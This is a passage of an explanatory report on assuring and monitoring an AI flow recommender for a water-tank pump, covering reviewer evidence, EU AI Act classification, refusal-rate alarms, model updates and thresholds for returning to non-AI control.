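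| What a reviewer should ask to see | What it should contain | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Path inventory | Every route to the pump and the date of its last connection test | Follow the cables back from the pump and look for one that isn't listed |
| Rule sources | The hazard, manual or permit behind each limit, with signatures | Ask an engineer to work out the switching point on paper |
| Test records | Wrong admissions and wrong refusals, including tests that failed and their repairs | Pick a few tests and have the team repeat them |
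| Fallback demonstration | Measured levels from a handover at the real tank | Watch one |
| Remaining assumptions | Each assumption, who is responsible for it, and what would make it false | Compare the list with the plant's recent maintenance |

A test record with no failures should make a reviewer suspicious, because it usually means the tests were too easy or someone removed failures from the record. Reviewers should spend the most time on the assumptions. For the tank, these include a floor area of 50 m², a single inlet pump that stops within 60 seconds, gauges accurate to 2 cm and no other source of water. Installing the second pump would make one of these assumptions false, even if the controller's software stayed the same.

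The reviewer still has to judge whether the evidence is enough. No accepted formula combines a proof, 3,000 tests and a demonstration into one probability, and Zheng and colleagues list combining evidence as an open research problem.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. AI requirements for machinery, including robot arms, will come from separate rules that must apply by the same date.

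A system already in service on the start date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A waterworks run by a town council should check whether its system falls into this group.

The tank's recommender may not be a safety component. The amended Act includes AI whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and AI whose failure would endanger them. It excludes AI used solely for things like performance optimisation, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. The recommender's purpose is to choose efficient flows, so its classification depends on what happens when it fails, which in turn depends on the execution controller, the fallback controller and the trip.

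The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classes an AI pressure sensor in a water network and a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not a system that forecasts demand on an electricity grid, because separate equipment handles the core safety functions. The utility's recommender also has separate safety functions, but its output changes the equipment, as with the traffic lights. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, the high-risk category applies only to operators officially designated as "critical entities". The utility has a reasonable argument that its recommender isn't high-risk, but it should put the argument in writing and take legal advice.

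Replacing the admission rules with a learned model would weaken that argument considerably, because the new model's purpose would be to prevent overflows. Fixed rules written by people don't count as an AI system under the Act.

EduVerse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the official text, lists requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires organisations that use these systems to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and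 support.

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no maximum failure rate. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards can presume they comply with the matching requirements, but few of those standards exist. The latest update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists only one for high-risk systems by October 2026, on quality management.

### Watching the system in service

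Once the recommender controls the pump, the number of refusals is the easiest warning sign to track. Suppose the trial led engineers to expect three a day. If refusals occur independently, ten or more in one day would happen by chance about once in two and a half years, so ten is a sensible threshold for an alarm. If refusals instead cluster, as they may on hot days when demand is unusual, the engineers should set the threshold from the daily variation they saw in the trial.

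Too few refusals are also a warning sign. Three days in a row without one would happen by chance in about one in 8,000 three-day periods. More likely, someone has left the bypass on or the controller has stopped evaluating a rule. A test program can check for this safely by sending the controller an expired copy of the current flow command every day. A working controller refuses the copy. If the controller accepts it, the log shows the failure and the pump keeps running at the same flow.

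Engineers should also count how often operators take over from the recommender and read the reasons they give. Ten interventions in a month because of low pressure in one district would suggest that the model lacks information about that district. CISA and its partners recommend regular review meetings that include the supplier and the operators. They also want suppliers to tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice.

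A new version of the model invalidates some earlier test results. The connection tests and the controller's handling of bad messages don't depend on the model, so those results remain valid if nothing else has changed. But the expected number of unsafe proposals, the rate of refusals and the results of the proposal-only trial all came from the old version. If the new one makes 500 unsafe proposals a year, the upper bound rises from 0.05 to 0.5 wrong admissions a year, and even that bound assumes the new model's mistakes resemble the ones in the 3,000 tests. Each update therefore needs another trial. A supplier that replaces the model every month would keep the tank in trials almost permanently, so the utility should insist on being able to stay with one version.

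Changes to the rules, the controller's software, the pump or the gauges require new tests of the controller, but the evidence about the model remains mostly valid.

The thresholds that CISA and its partners recommend for returning to non-AI control could work as follows at the tank:

- The execution controller hands over to the fallback controller immediately if it has no trustworthy level reading, if attestation fails, or if it refuses three proposals in a row.
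- The PLC does the same if the execution controller stops responding.
- An engineer withdraws the model's authority the same day after any wrong admission, or if the recorder shows a command to the PLC that is missing from the controller's log.
- The operations manager withdraws it if an assumption in the safety case is no longer true, or if the monthly comparison shows that the fallback controller would have done just as well.

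A wrong admission should count even if the float switch prevented any damage. If the test bound of 0.05 a year was right, the chance of a wrong admission in the first year was at most about 5 percent. The engineers should therefore suspect an error in the tests or assumptions before they attribute it to chance. Until they have found the cause and repeated the tests it affects, the model can go back to giving advice while an operator sets the pump.
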